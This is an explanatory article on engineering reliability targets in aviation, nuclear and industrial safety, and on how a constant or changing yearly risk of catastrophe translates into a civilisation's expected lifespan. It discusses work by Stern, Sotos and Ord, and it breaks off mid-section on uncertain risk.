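# Reliability targets for technologies whose failure could be irreversible, and the expected lifespan that a yearly risk implies

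## What is a reliability target, and how do engineers set one?

A reliability target is the highest probability of a specified failure that a regulator, customer or designer will allow. Regulators set such targets for aircraft systems, nuclear reactors, and chemical plants and the housing near them. A target always specifies a failure, a number and a unit. For a nuclear reactor, it might be no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

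Engineers developed reliability targets for machines whose failures kill people but leave a society that can find the cause and build a better machine. A few technologies might fail in a way that leaves nobody to do either. For those technologies, the question is what yearly probability of failure would be low enough, and how long a civilisation using them could expect to last. This section begins with the ordinary targets because people who propose limits on extinction risk usually start with them.

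An irreversible failure is one after which nobody can restore what was lost. Any fatal accident is irreversible for the person who dies, but here the word refers to losses at the level of a civilisation or a species. Human extinction is the clearest case. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

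It also matters whether people run a risk once or keep running it. The first test of a new kind of bomb carries a one-off risk, which is over if the test goes well. Keeping an arsenal on alert carries a risk that recurs every year for as long as the arsenal exists. Over several decades, a limit of 1 percent a year therefore allows a much larger total risk than a limit of 1 percent on a single test.

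### Units, conversions and nines

A probability of failure is meaningful only when the exposure it covers is stated. Aviation authorities use flight hours, and nuclear regulators use reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A system that stands idle until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, has a limit per demand, or each time it must act. Designers of bridges and buildings often use a probability over the structure's whole lifetime. Units vary even within one industry. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people quote aviation accidents per million flights, departures or flight hours, and it prefers hours because time of exposure relates best to people's lives.

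Converting between units takes one formula. If a failure has probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n periods is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the cumulative risk. When n times p is far below 1, the cumulative risk is almost exactly n times p, so engineers just multiply. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, running for 60 years, has a cumulative risk of 0.598 percent by the formula and 0.6 percent by multiplication. The shortcut becomes inaccurate when n times p is larger. For a risk of 1 percent a year over a century, multiplication gives 100 percent, while the formula gives 63 percent.

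The same relation converts a lifetime limit into a yearly one. A limit of 1 percent over 100 years comes to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Converting a limit per demand into a yearly one requires the number of demands per year. A shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands and has to act twice a year will fail when needed about once every 5,000 years.

Engineers often shorten all this to "nines". A system that works with probability 99.9 percent has three nines, and in general n nines means a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ, that is, one in 10 to the power n. Nines carry their unit with them, though people tend to drop it. A machine that runs continuously, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ an hour, has nine nines per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the same machine has about five nines per year, and about three per century. (The "five nines" of the telephone and computing industries is usually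 something else again, the share of time a service is up, which is a sensible measure only for things that somebody can repair.)

The words attached to these numbers also differ between industries. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a paper that looks to older industries for ways of managing risks from AI, reports that the International Electrotechnical Commission reserves "incredible" for failures with a chance below 1 in 10 million a year. Aviation's rarest class is "extremely improbable", on the order of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The aviation figure is a hundred times smaller, but it applies to each hour of flight rather than each year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and sits exactly at the aviation limit has a yearly probability of 3 in a million, thirty times the threshold for "incredible".

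### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its limits in an advisory circular, a document describing one acceptable way to comply with the law. The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies these limits to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever combination of faults caused them. More severe effects must be rarer.

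| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a small number of serious or fatal injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
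| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Catastrophic" is a modest word here. For the FAA, two deaths are enough.

The last row goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British aviation officials put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). They estimated that roughly 10 percent of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems rather than from weather, crew error or other causes. They therefore reasoned that all the systems on a new aircraft together should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

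That left a practical difficulty. A total of 10⁻⁷ is a limit on a sum, and nobody can check a sum until somebody has analysed every system on the aircraft, a task the FAA's history calls onerous and somewhat impractical. So the British authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

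The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same account in its guidance on rule 25.1309, published alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. EASA says that the figure of 100, used in the last step, was assumed "arbitrarily".

Officials therefore arrived at one in a billion by multiplying the past accident rate by a rough estimate of the share caused by aircraft systems, then dividing by a guess of 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Had they guessed 1,000, the limit for airliners would be 10⁻¹⁰. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA also plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over cities, though these aircraft may not have 100 such conditions.

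Because the limit applies to each flight hour, the risk over the life of an aircraft type depends on how many hours the whole fleet flies. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 90,000 hours before it retires, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A single failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour then has about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as something not anticipated in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would produce about nine accidents. If the manufacturer sells ten times as many aircraft, each condition is more likely than not to occur at least once.

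The probability per flight hour is an average, which EASA defines as the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. In practice, analysts take the probability for one typical flight and divide it by the flight's length. A fault that is dangerous only at touchdown, with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight, therefore counts as 10⁻⁹ per hour on an aircraft whose average flight lasts five hours.

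The FAA does not treat meeting the number as sufficient. It states that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It gives priority to a non-numerical requirement that no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is, with only narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects ever to see it. For this reason, the original Concorde standard set no numerical limit for individual catastrophic conditions.

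Designers meet the rule with redundancy. Suppose two channels of a control system each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹. But suppose one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels together, such as a fire in a shared bay or the same mistake in both sets of software. The joint probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. A common-cause failure is a single event like this that disables several safeguards the designers had assumed would fail independently. The FAA asks manufacturers to look for such causes by examining the aircraft zone by zone, by tracing the effects of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and by checking for shared errors of specification, manufacture and maintenance. A later section covers the dispute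 over whether anyone can demonstrate a probability as low as 10⁻⁹.

### Reactors, and what a limit means for a fleet

Nuclear regulators set their limits at an earlier stage of an accident. Core damage means that the fuel overheats and begins to fail. It ruins the reactor, but it harms people outside only if radioactive material also escapes from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. According to Wasil and colleagues, a reactor's designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The limit for a large release is customarily about ten times lower, near 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. It is lower because the containment can prevent a release even after the core is damaged. If the containment fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, a reactor that meets the first limit also meets the second.

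The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a goal based on the risk to people near the plant. The risk of death that a reactor accident adds should stay below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans already face. For someone whose yearly chance of dying in an ordinary accident is 1 in 2,000, the limit would be 1 in 2 million per year. This kind of goal depends entirely on the existing risk, because it treats a reactor as acceptable if it adds very little to that risk.

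Aviation and nuclear limits are closer than they look, because aviation limits are set per hour and nuclear limits per year. A limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about eleven times looser than the limit on one catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, and about nine times tighter than the 10⁻⁷ allowed for all such conditions together.

The world's total risk of a core-damage accident depends on the number of reactors as well as the limit on each one. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a risk of exactly 10⁻⁴ a year, the fleet would have an expected 0.044 core-damage accidents a year, or one in roughly 23 years. The chance of at least one in any given 23-year period would be 64 percent. Reducing the expected rate to one accident in 1,000 years across the fleet would mean holding each reactor to about 2.3 in a million a year, and tightening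 that limit whenever a country built more. The regulator of a single plant has no reason to calculate the fleet's total risk, but that total is the only figure that matters for a failure that could end everything.

### Unacceptable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

British regulators set two limits on risk instead of the single limit described so far. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, traces this scheme to a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable except in special circumstances. Risks below the lower limit are broadly acceptable and require little further action. Risks between the limits are tolerable, which means that society accepts them in return for some benefit, but only if whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable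 (ALARP).

The numbers are in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. Industry uses that document widely, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE draws the upper line at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, and at 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower line is about 1 in a million for both groups. Open University teaching material on risk suggests restating yearly figures over a hypothetical 70-year lifetime, which turns the upper line for the public into a 0.7 percent chance of death, or about one person in 140.

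One in 140 is a high risk for a regulator to call tolerable, but HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. In practice, the ALARP condition constrains these industries more, and in most cases it means following recognised good practice whatever the calculated risk.

HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants shows how far a limit depends on the cost of meeting it. HSE advises against most significant developments if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. Residents of new and old houses matter equally, but refusing planning permission is cheap, whereas making an existing plant or estate safer is expensive. The 1992 nuclear document, available from ONR, the British nuclear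 regulator, also warns that although other industries were taking up the approach, precisely the same limits should not necessarily apply to all of them.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

All the British limits above protect an individual, and a limit on individual risk doesn't account for whether deaths happen separately or all at once. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by a local plant. The plant might kill about one resident a year in scattered accidents, or it might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing the whole town at once and otherwise kill nobody. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases. Yet few people would consider the cases equivalent, and an accident in the second would leave nobody to rebuild the town.

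To judge the risk of many deaths at once, regulators plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually with both scales in powers of ten. An F-N line on this plot limits how often accidents of each size or larger may happen, and it falls as N rises. HSE fixes one point on the line for a single major industrial activity, where it regards an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

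That point comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Official reports examined the risks to the surrounding population, Parliament discussed the reports, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE took that judgement as evidence of what society will tolerate. It cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

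Extending one point to larger accidents means choosing a slope, and that choice involves a moral judgment. A slope of −1 counts each death equally, however many people die in the same accident. An accident ten times larger must then be ten times rarer, so F times N stays constant. Under HSE's criterion, that product is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. If accidents follow the line exactly, each tenfold band of accident sizes contributes the same expected number of deaths. Accidents killing between 50 and 500 people contribute about 0.023 deaths a year, and so do those killing between 5,000 and 50,000.

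A slope of −2 is risk-averse because it requires an accident ten times larger to be a hundred times rarer. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations have used this slope. If both lines start from HSE's point, the limits they set diverge quickly as accidents get larger.

| Deaths, N or more | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
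| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

Supporters of the steeper line argue that a large disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes, because it overwhelms hospitals, empties a district and destroys trust in the industry. Opponents argue that the steeper line makes the regulator spend more to prevent one death in a large accident than one death in a small one, which is unfair to the people who die in small accidents. Both sides have in mind accidents that leave the surrounding population alive. A later section covers what happens when such a line is extended to the whole population of the world.

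### What these targets take for granted

The limits on aircraft, reactors and chemical works were set in different decades and for different reasons, but they all assume that the worst accident does limited damage and that whatever fails can be replaced. An airliner carries a few hundred people, and a chemical works threatens the population within reach of it. An airline can buy another aircraft, and other power stations can take over from a ruined reactor. After the core-damage accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, most of the world's other reactors kept running or later restarted, and their regulators imposed new requirements.

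The most important part of the process is correcting the rules after an accident. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out an instruction in that law to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. Regulators sometimes revise the rules without waiting for a crash. In 2020, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* added requirements on latent failures, which are faults that go unnoticed until a second fault makes them dangerous. Despite these revisions, the FAA has kept the probabilities from Concorde because, it says, aircraft built under the rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

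The first number in the derivation came from the record of past accidents, and the record since then is the reason for keeping the last one. There is no such record for extinction, either to supply a first number or to justify keeping the last. HSE came near this problem in 2001, when it listed considerations that had no generally agreed weight among regulators, including "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way".

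## How long does something last if it has the same chance of failing every year?

Suppose a civilisation depends on one system, and every year that system has the same probability p of failing in a way that ends the civilisation. Engineers call p the hazard rate, meaning the probability of failing in the next period, given survival until then. We can calculate the chance of lasting a century or a millennium, and the average lifespan, from p alone. The calculations below assume that p is known and never changes, and a later section drops both assumptions.

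### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

The system gets through one year with probability 1 − p. To last n years it has to do this n times in a row, so its probability of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If something has the same probability p of failing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. The median lifespan is the number of years at which this chance falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the median is about 0.69/p. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore gives a median lifespan of about 693 years.

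The expected lifespan is the average over all possible lifespans, weighted by their probabilities. Call it L. The system uses up its first year whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it then enters the second year, facing exactly the risk it faced at the start, so it again has L years ahead of it on average. That means

L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p.

A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives a mean of 1,000 years. (The derivation counts the year of failure as a full year, which matters only when p is large.)

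Real failures don't wait for the end of the year. If we cut each year into many short intervals and share the risk equally among them, the probability of surviving for a time t approaches

e^(−pt),

where e is about 2.718. Here p is strictly a rate per year instead of a probability, but the difference is tiny for small risks. A rate of 1 percent a year produces a 0.995 percent chance of failing within the year. Statisticians call this pattern of lifespans the exponential distribution, and the year-by-year version the geometric distribution.

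Engineers use a constant failure rate partly because it is simple, but also because it fits some real patterns of failure. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in *Exponential*, a page of its reliability handbook, that many components fail often when new and again when they wear out, with a long period in between when the failure rate is steady. The exponential model suits that middle period, as well as failures triggered by outside events that arrive at a steady average rate, such as cosmic-ray particles.

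### A process with no memory

If a system has the same chance of failing every year and a mean lifespan of 1,000 years, a system that has already run for 900 years will last another 1,000 years on average.

The answer follows from the survival formula. The chance of lasting another t years, given that the system has already lasted s years, is the chance of lasting s + t years divided by the chance of lasting s years:

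(1 − p)^(s + t) ÷ (1 − p)^s = (1 − p)^t.

If the chance of failing is the same every year, the years already survived don't affect the chance of surviving the next one. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless. *The Exponential Distribution*, a set of teaching notes on probability from Random Services, includes a proof that the exponential is the only continuous distribution of lifespans with this property. In a memoryless process, the chance of surviving two periods in a row is the chance of surviving the first multiplied by the chance of surviving a period as long as the second. The chance of surviving n years is therefore the chance of surviving one year raised to the power n. The same argument extends to fractions of a year, and from there to every length of time.

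Past survival therefore doesn't change a system's chance of failing in the next year. A civilisation that survives a century at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year starts the next century with the same yearly risk. Its prospects improve only if something lowers p, such as a better design or a treaty. For someone who doesn't know p, however, a long run of survival can be evidence that p was low all along.

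### Why most systems fail before the average

If we put t = 1/p into the continuous formula, the probability of surviving to the mean lifespan is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. The other 63 percent of systems fail earlier, whatever the constant failure rate. In NIST's example, the rate is 0.01 an hour, so the mean life is 100 hours, and 63.21 percent of units have failed by then.

The mean lifespan is longer than the median because a few systems last several times the mean and pull it up, while no system can last less than zero years. With a mean of 1,000 years, a quarter of systems fail within 288 years and half within 693. A quarter last beyond 1,386 years, and one in twenty beyond 3,000. Failure is more likely in the first year than in any other, because a system can fail in a later year only if it survives the years before.

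The standard deviation of the lifespan, the usual measure of its spread, is as large as the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared lifespan minus the square of the average lifespan. Random Services shows that the average squared lifespan under a constant rate p is 2/p². Subtracting the square of the average, 1/p², leaves a variance of 1/p², so the standard deviation is 1/p.

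A light bulb manufacturer can tolerate wide variation in how long individual bulbs last, because good and bad luck largely cancel across a big batch. The average life of 10,000 bulbs will usually fall within a percent or two of the expected life. A civilisation has only one lifespan, so even if its expected lifespan is 1,000 years, it could end next year or in 4,000 years.

### Lifespans for a range of yearly risks

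| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Mean lifespan | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 100 years | 69 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 years | 693 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 years | 6,930 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 100,000 years | 69,300 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1 million years | 693,000 years |

The yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 in the table has had some influence on public policy. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government, had to compare costs today with harms centuries away. Stern gave future people's welfare less weight only because those people might never exist, not because they would live later. He assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century, so welfare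 a century from now gets about 90 percent of the weight of welfare today.

Assuming a constant yearly risk also keeps the total value of the future finite. If every year of human life were equally good and nothing threatened to end it, that total would have no limit. With a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the future is worth 1,000 years at the present level, which is humanity's expected lifespan. Stern assumed the 0.1 percent figure for an economic model and did not base it on a measurement of the danger. At that rate, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm.

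Something with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year lasts 10,000 years on average. Nuclear designers have to meet this yearly risk figure for core damage in a single reactor, and Britain uses it as the upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the public. Neither limit was meant for civilisations, and nobody exposed to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death expects to live for 10,000 years, since illness and old age come first. A civilisation has no fixed natural lifespan, so a risk that would hardly alter one person's life expectancy could determine how long the civilisation lasts.

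### One in a billion an hour, applied to a civilisation

Imagine a system that exactly meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for one catastrophic failure condition, runs without pause, and ends civilisation if it fails. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the risk is

8,760 × 10⁻⁹ = 8.76 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1 in 114,000. The mean lifespan is about 114,000 years and the median about 79,000. The risk per century is a little under 0.09 percent.

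However, the limit covers only one failure condition, and the officials who derived it assumed that an aircraft has up to 100 of them. If the civilisation's system also has 100 independent ways to fail catastrophically, each exactly at the limit, the total rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour, or 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The mean lifespan falls to about 1,140 years and the median to about 790. The risk per century rises to 8.4 percent, which is close to what Stern assumed for all causes of extinction together.

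A civilisation that depended on ten such systems would last about 114 years on average, and would more likely than not end within a century. Airline passengers are safe at these rates because each of them spends only a few hours at a time on board, and because a crash destroys one aircraft out of thousands. Everyone alive would be exposed to the imagined system for all 8,760 hours of every year. The example assumes that every failure condition occurs as often as the rules allow, but many conditions on a real aircraft are much rarer. If the average condition were ten times rarer than its limit, the mean lifespan with 100 of them would be about 11,400 years.

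### What happens when there are several hazards

The step from one failure condition to 100 relied on adding their rates. If any of several hazards could end a civilisation, it survives the year only by escaping every one of them. When the hazards are independent, its chance of doing so is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for a series system, which is a machine that stops when any one part fails. According to a reliability handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their weapons, the rule goes back to German engineers working on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War. A machine with 100 essential parts, each of which works 99 percent of the time, will work only 37 percent of the time.

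In the continuous version, multiplying the survival probabilities means adding the exponents. Two hazards with rates p₁ and p₂ give a survival probability of e^(−(p₁ + p₂)t), the same as a single hazard with the combined rate. Rates also add when they change over time. The US Army Corps of Engineers notes in *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, that the failure rates in a series system add up whatever distributions the components follow.

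Adding the risks of separate hazards assumes that the hazards are independent, as NIST's handbook cautions in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*. But when any one of the hazards could end everything, the total risk can't be higher than the sum, provided that each figure already includes the cases in which one disaster sets off another. Suppose two disasters each have a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. If they always strike together, the chance that at least one happens is 1 in 1,000, and if they never coincide it is 2 in 1,000. With redundant safeguards, however, a common cause of failure makes the true risk higher than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

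Because rates add, the highest one mostly determines the lifespan. A civilisation facing three hazards, at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, has a total risk of 0.00111 a year and a mean lifespan of 901 years.

| Hazard removed | Remaining yearly risk | Mean lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00111 | 901 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00110 | 909 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00101 | 990 years |
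| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00011 | 9,091 years |

Removing the smallest hazard adds about eight years to the civilisation's expected lifespan, while removing the largest adds more than eight thousand. The chance that a given hazard ends the civilisation is its rate divided by the total rate, which is about 90 percent for the largest and 0.9 percent for the smallest.

Small hazards can still matter. Once the civilisation has dealt with the largest hazard, removing the smallest raises its mean lifespan from 9,091 years to 10,000, a gain of 909 years, compared with eight while the largest hazard remains. The benefit of removing a small hazard depends on how long the civilisation would otherwise last, so the work is worth more to people who expect the larger dangers to be solved.

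### Three thousand people who could each end civilisation

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, has applied the same arithmetic to people. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) models how long civilisations capable of communicating across space might last. Sotos was concerned that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of people the power to end civilisation, which very few have had so far.

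If N people act independently and each has the same probability P of ending civilisation in any given year, the probability that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ny), and its median lifespan is about 0.69/(NP) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos considers 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Together they create a risk of about 0.3 percent a year, which gives a median lifespan of 231 years.

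Adding one more such person shortens the median by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 of them, the median is 23 years, and adding another shortens it by less than seven hours. Each addition shortens the median by its current value divided by the new number of people. Because the median also shrinks as people are added, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of people.

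Each such person adds the same one-in-a-million risk per year, but shortens the median by less when there are already many of them. If only one existed, the median would be about 693,000 years, and a second would shorten it by nearly 347,000. The 3,001st shortens it by only 28 days because the first 3,000 have already reduced it so much. Removing a few of them would therefore help very little. To reach a median of 10,000 years, a civilisation would have to reduce their number from 3,000 to about 69.

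Sotos uses the result to argue that superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, would add little to the danger. In his model it is one more entity able to end civilisation. He counts an entity with k times the usual yearly probability of doing so as k people, which works as long as no entity's probability is above about 0.1. A superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as one biologist would then count as another hundred biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". It would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by about seven years.

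The argument is much weaker if the new entity is very dangerous. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, the same risk as 50,000 biologists. By his formula, that would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 people capable of ending civilisation is nearer and more probable than murderous software. That is a forecast about biotechnology and AI, and adding hazards together can't settle it. Another of his examples shows how much one entity can matter. If 2,755 billionaires each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing an engineered plague that ended civilisation, the median would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15 percent chance instead, it would be 4.2 years.

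The inputs are also guesses. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people with the necessary knowledge. He counts about 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough indication of how many might have that knowledge. If all of them belonged in the model, the median would be under four years. But publishing such articles is a weak sign that someone could design, build and release such a plague, and Sotos acknowledges that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition.

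### Common mistakes

People often read 1/p as a safe period, so that a disaster expected once in 1,000 years seems to leave most of a millennium before anyone need worry. In fact there is a 63 percent chance that it happens within those 1,000 years. Hydrologists have the same trouble with the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and a 26 percent chance of occurring during a 30-year mortgage. (Physicists' claim that a collider was safe to run for 500 million years, which a later section examines, invites the same misreading.)

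The length of a safe period depends on how much total risk is acceptable. For small risks, the period is about the acceptable risk divided by the yearly risk, p. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable total is 1 percent, the safe period is ten years. Accepting 5 percent extends it to 51 years, still only about a twentieth of the mean lifespan of 1,000 years.

Multiplying the yearly risk p by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk only while the product is small. Over long periods, it can give probabilities above 100 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it gives 200 percent for 2,000 years, when the true figure is 86 percent. For an airline, 200 percent would mean two expected accidents, because the airline replaces the lost aircraft and keeps flying. A civilisation can end only once, so the product includes failures that could never happen.

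Dividing a century's risk by 100 to get a yearly risk causes the opposite error. A 50 percent risk of extinction per century would become 0.5 percent a year, which implies a mean lifespan of 200 years. The constant yearly risk that produces 50 percent over a century is 0.69 percent, which implies a mean lifespan of about 144 years.

Comparing a yearly figure directly with one for a century or a lifetime is also misleading. Stern's 0.1 percent a year comes to 9.5 percent a century, about twice a 5 percent risk of extinction this century, even though the 5 percent sounds far worse. For his dangerous superintelligence, Sotos used a 2008 survey of researchers that gave a 5 percent chance of a superintelligent machine killing a billion people before 2100, but he changed this to 5 percent a year to be generous to the opposing view. Spread evenly over the 92 years, the survey's figure is about 0.056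 percent a year, equivalent to the risk from some 560 of his biologists. A risk of 5 percent a year is equivalent to 50,000 biologists and would amount to 99 percent over the same period.

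## What happens to expected lifespan when the risk changes or is not known?

The last section calculated lifespans from a known, constant yearly risk. For real civilisations, the risk changes and is unknown. For example, nuclear war was impossible in 1900, and nobody knows how probable it is now. How the risk changes over time determines whether a civilisation has any chance of lasting indefinitely, and not knowing the risk makes "expected lifespan" a much less useful number than it seems.

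### Can a civilisation last for ever?

Any constant risk, however small, makes failure certain in the end, though a smaller risk postpones it. If the risk per period is p, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, whether p is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

If the risk changes from period to period, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one, as it was for several hazards in a single year. Provided no single risk is 100 percent, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum of the risks, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is finite. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the chance of surviving the first n periods is at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks, so it falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some period add up to less than one half. The chance of ever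 failing after that period is then also below one half, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The civilisation also has some chance of surviving the earlier periods, so it has some chance of lasting for ever.

A civilisation's risk can fall every century and still leave it no chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first century, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 99/(99 + n), which is one half after 99 centuries and one tenth after 891, and approaches zero as n grows. Suppose instead that the risk in each century is 1 percent divided by the square of the century's number, so it falls to a quarter of a percent in the second century and a ninth of a percent in the third. The risks for all centuries then add up to only 1.64 percent, and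 the chance of surviving for ever is 98.4 percent.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares a constant risk with a falling one. If humanity held existential risk at 1 percent per century, it would last 100 centuries on average, only about 5 percent of the time humans have already survived. But if it cut the risk by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent to 0.81 percent and so on, its chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be 90.46 percent. The risks for all centuries add up to 1% ÷ 0.1, or 10 percent, and more than half of that total falls in the first seven centuries. This is why Ord thinks humanity should treat risk as a budget for its whole future, a proposal that a later section covers.

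The result depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. In a series like Ord's, the risks add up to the first century's risk divided by the fraction by which the risk falls each century. If that fraction were a hundredth instead of a tenth, the total would be 100 percent and the chance of surviving forever would be about 37 percent. If the risk instead started at 10 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance would be almost the same, at 36 percent.

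"For ever" is an idealisation, since the last stars will eventually burn out. If a civilisation could last at most a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would give it a total risk of about 1 percent, so its yearly risk wouldn't need to keep falling. But that is an extraordinarily low risk to hold for so long, and it is hard to imagine a civilisation reaching it without starting from a higher risk and lowering it.

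### Three lifespans from one uncertain risk

Suppose the risk is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent per century. A civilisation would last 100 centuries on average at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower one. There are at least three ways to get a single lifespan from these two possibilities.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifespan | Average the two mean lifespans | 5,050 centuries |
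| Median lifespan | Average the two chances of survival, and find when the result reaches one half | About 340 centuries |
| 1 ÷ average rate | Average the two rates to get 0.505%, then divide | 198 centuries |

The hopeful case accounts for 5,000 of the 5,050 centuries in the mean. If we cut its rate tenfold, to 0.001 percent, the mean rises to 50,050 centuries, but the median rises only to about 520 and the last figure hardly changes. The mean rises this much even though the pessimistic case is unchanged and just as likely as before.

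The last figure is too low to be the mean because it treats 0.505 percent as the risk in every century, when that is the risk only in the first. A constant risk of 0.505 percent would leave a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, but the true chance is 45 percent. Nearly all of that 45 percent comes from the possibility that the rate was low from the start.

The longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is to be facing the lower rate, because a civilisation facing the higher rate would usually have failed within 100 centuries. Survival therefore lowers the effective hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next century for someone who doesn't know the true rate.

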